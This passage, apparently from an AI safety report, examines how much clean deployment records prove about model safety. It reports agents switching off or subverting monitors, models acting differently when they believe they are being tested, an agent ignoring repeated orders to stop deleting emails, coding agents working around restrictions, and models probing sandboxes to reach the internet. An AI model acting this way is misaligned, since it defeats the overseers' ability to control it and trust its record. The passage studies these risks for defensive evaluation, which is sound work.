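Even a complete record covers only the tasks that people happened to send. Suppose 1 task in 20 million offers a chance to do serious harm, and the model always does the harm when it can. It still has a 90% chance of completing 2 million tasks without an incident. A model that would never do the harm is certain to have a clean record, so a clean record raises the odds that the model is safe by only about 11%.

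More use would eventually distinguish the two models only if ordinary tasks sometimes offer that chance. Some chances may arise only when a company gives an agent control of critical systems. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* raises a similar concern that learning from deployment may fail to anticipate the most dangerous situations, where something changes abruptly.

A failure may also go unrecorded if an agent switches off the monitor before doing something harmful. Rein and Kaufman examined whether agents could disable or subvert OpenAI's monitors and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

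Another problem with tests is that models can behave differently when they judge that they are being tested. A common reply is that field records should reveal what tests miss, because real use is the setting least like a test. AI Productivity provides some support for this. It reports that GPT-5 judged that it was being evaluated 10% of the time in standard tests, and substantially less often in evaluations based on production use.

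Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that some models in real use wrongly concluded they were being tested. The observed failure rate is still valid because it already includes such tasks, but it can predict future failures poorly if models start making this mistake more or less often. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes a task is real, and it mistakes half of its real tasks for tests. If it later mistakes only 5% of them for tests, its failure rate almost doubles.

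The argument against relying on a good record holds only if harmful behaviour is concentrated in situations that past use rarely included, and those situations become more common or much more harmful. It does not require the model to be deceiving anyone. The reply to it holds only if monitors recognise the harm and behaviour in minor cases predicts behaviour in serious ones. For example, an agent that ignores repeated orders to stop deleting emails, as one did in the posts on X, would have to be more likely than others to ignore such orders at a power station.

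OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives each side some support. By March, it had seen its coding agents become "overly eager to work around restrictions", and in July its agents got around restrictions on a much larger scale. The field data had shown this kind of behaviour in advance, but the absence of severe alerts had not ruled out a severe incident. Developers should therefore treat small violations as warnings, even when there are no severe ones, because the absence of severe violations is only weak evidence of safety.

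### Which claims field data can support now

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Can field data provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of harmless requests | 10,000 random audits with 100 errors | Yes |
| A common type of harmful output occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 random audits without a case | Yes, if reviewers recognise it |
| An agent attempts a forbidden tool call in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 clean tasks with complete tool logs | Yes, for the monitored tools |
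| A model will not enable a first catastrophic misuse | Far more than a clean record | No |
| A model will not escape human control | Far more than a clean record | No |

Field data work well for counting forbidden tool calls because software can log every attempt to open a blocked file or use a blocked account, even if nobody notices any harm. The log can still fail to show when an agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use.

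Catastrophic misuse is much harder to observe. A developer may see only a series of ordinary-looking chemistry questions, while the harm happens elsewhere and much later. Attackers also look for requests that the monitors miss, so past requests are a poor sample of future ones.

The required limits are also far too low to confirm from field data. Sixty days without a catastrophe support an upper limit of about 18 catastrophes a year, roughly 180 million times the yearly limit of one in ten million in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Four years without one would reduce the limit to 0.75 a year, but only by treating every model from those years as the same system. The sixty-day gap of more than eight orders of magnitude is also far beyond the tested range of the forecasts of rare behaviour described earlier.

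An argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe has to rely mainly on safeguards that developers can test separately. For example, OpenAI repeatedly has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside their sandboxes. Many failed attempts are evidence that the sandboxes can contain those models, while one success reveals a gap that needs fixing. Developers have to start the tests again with each more capable model, because an escape that was too difficult for the old model may be easy for the new one.
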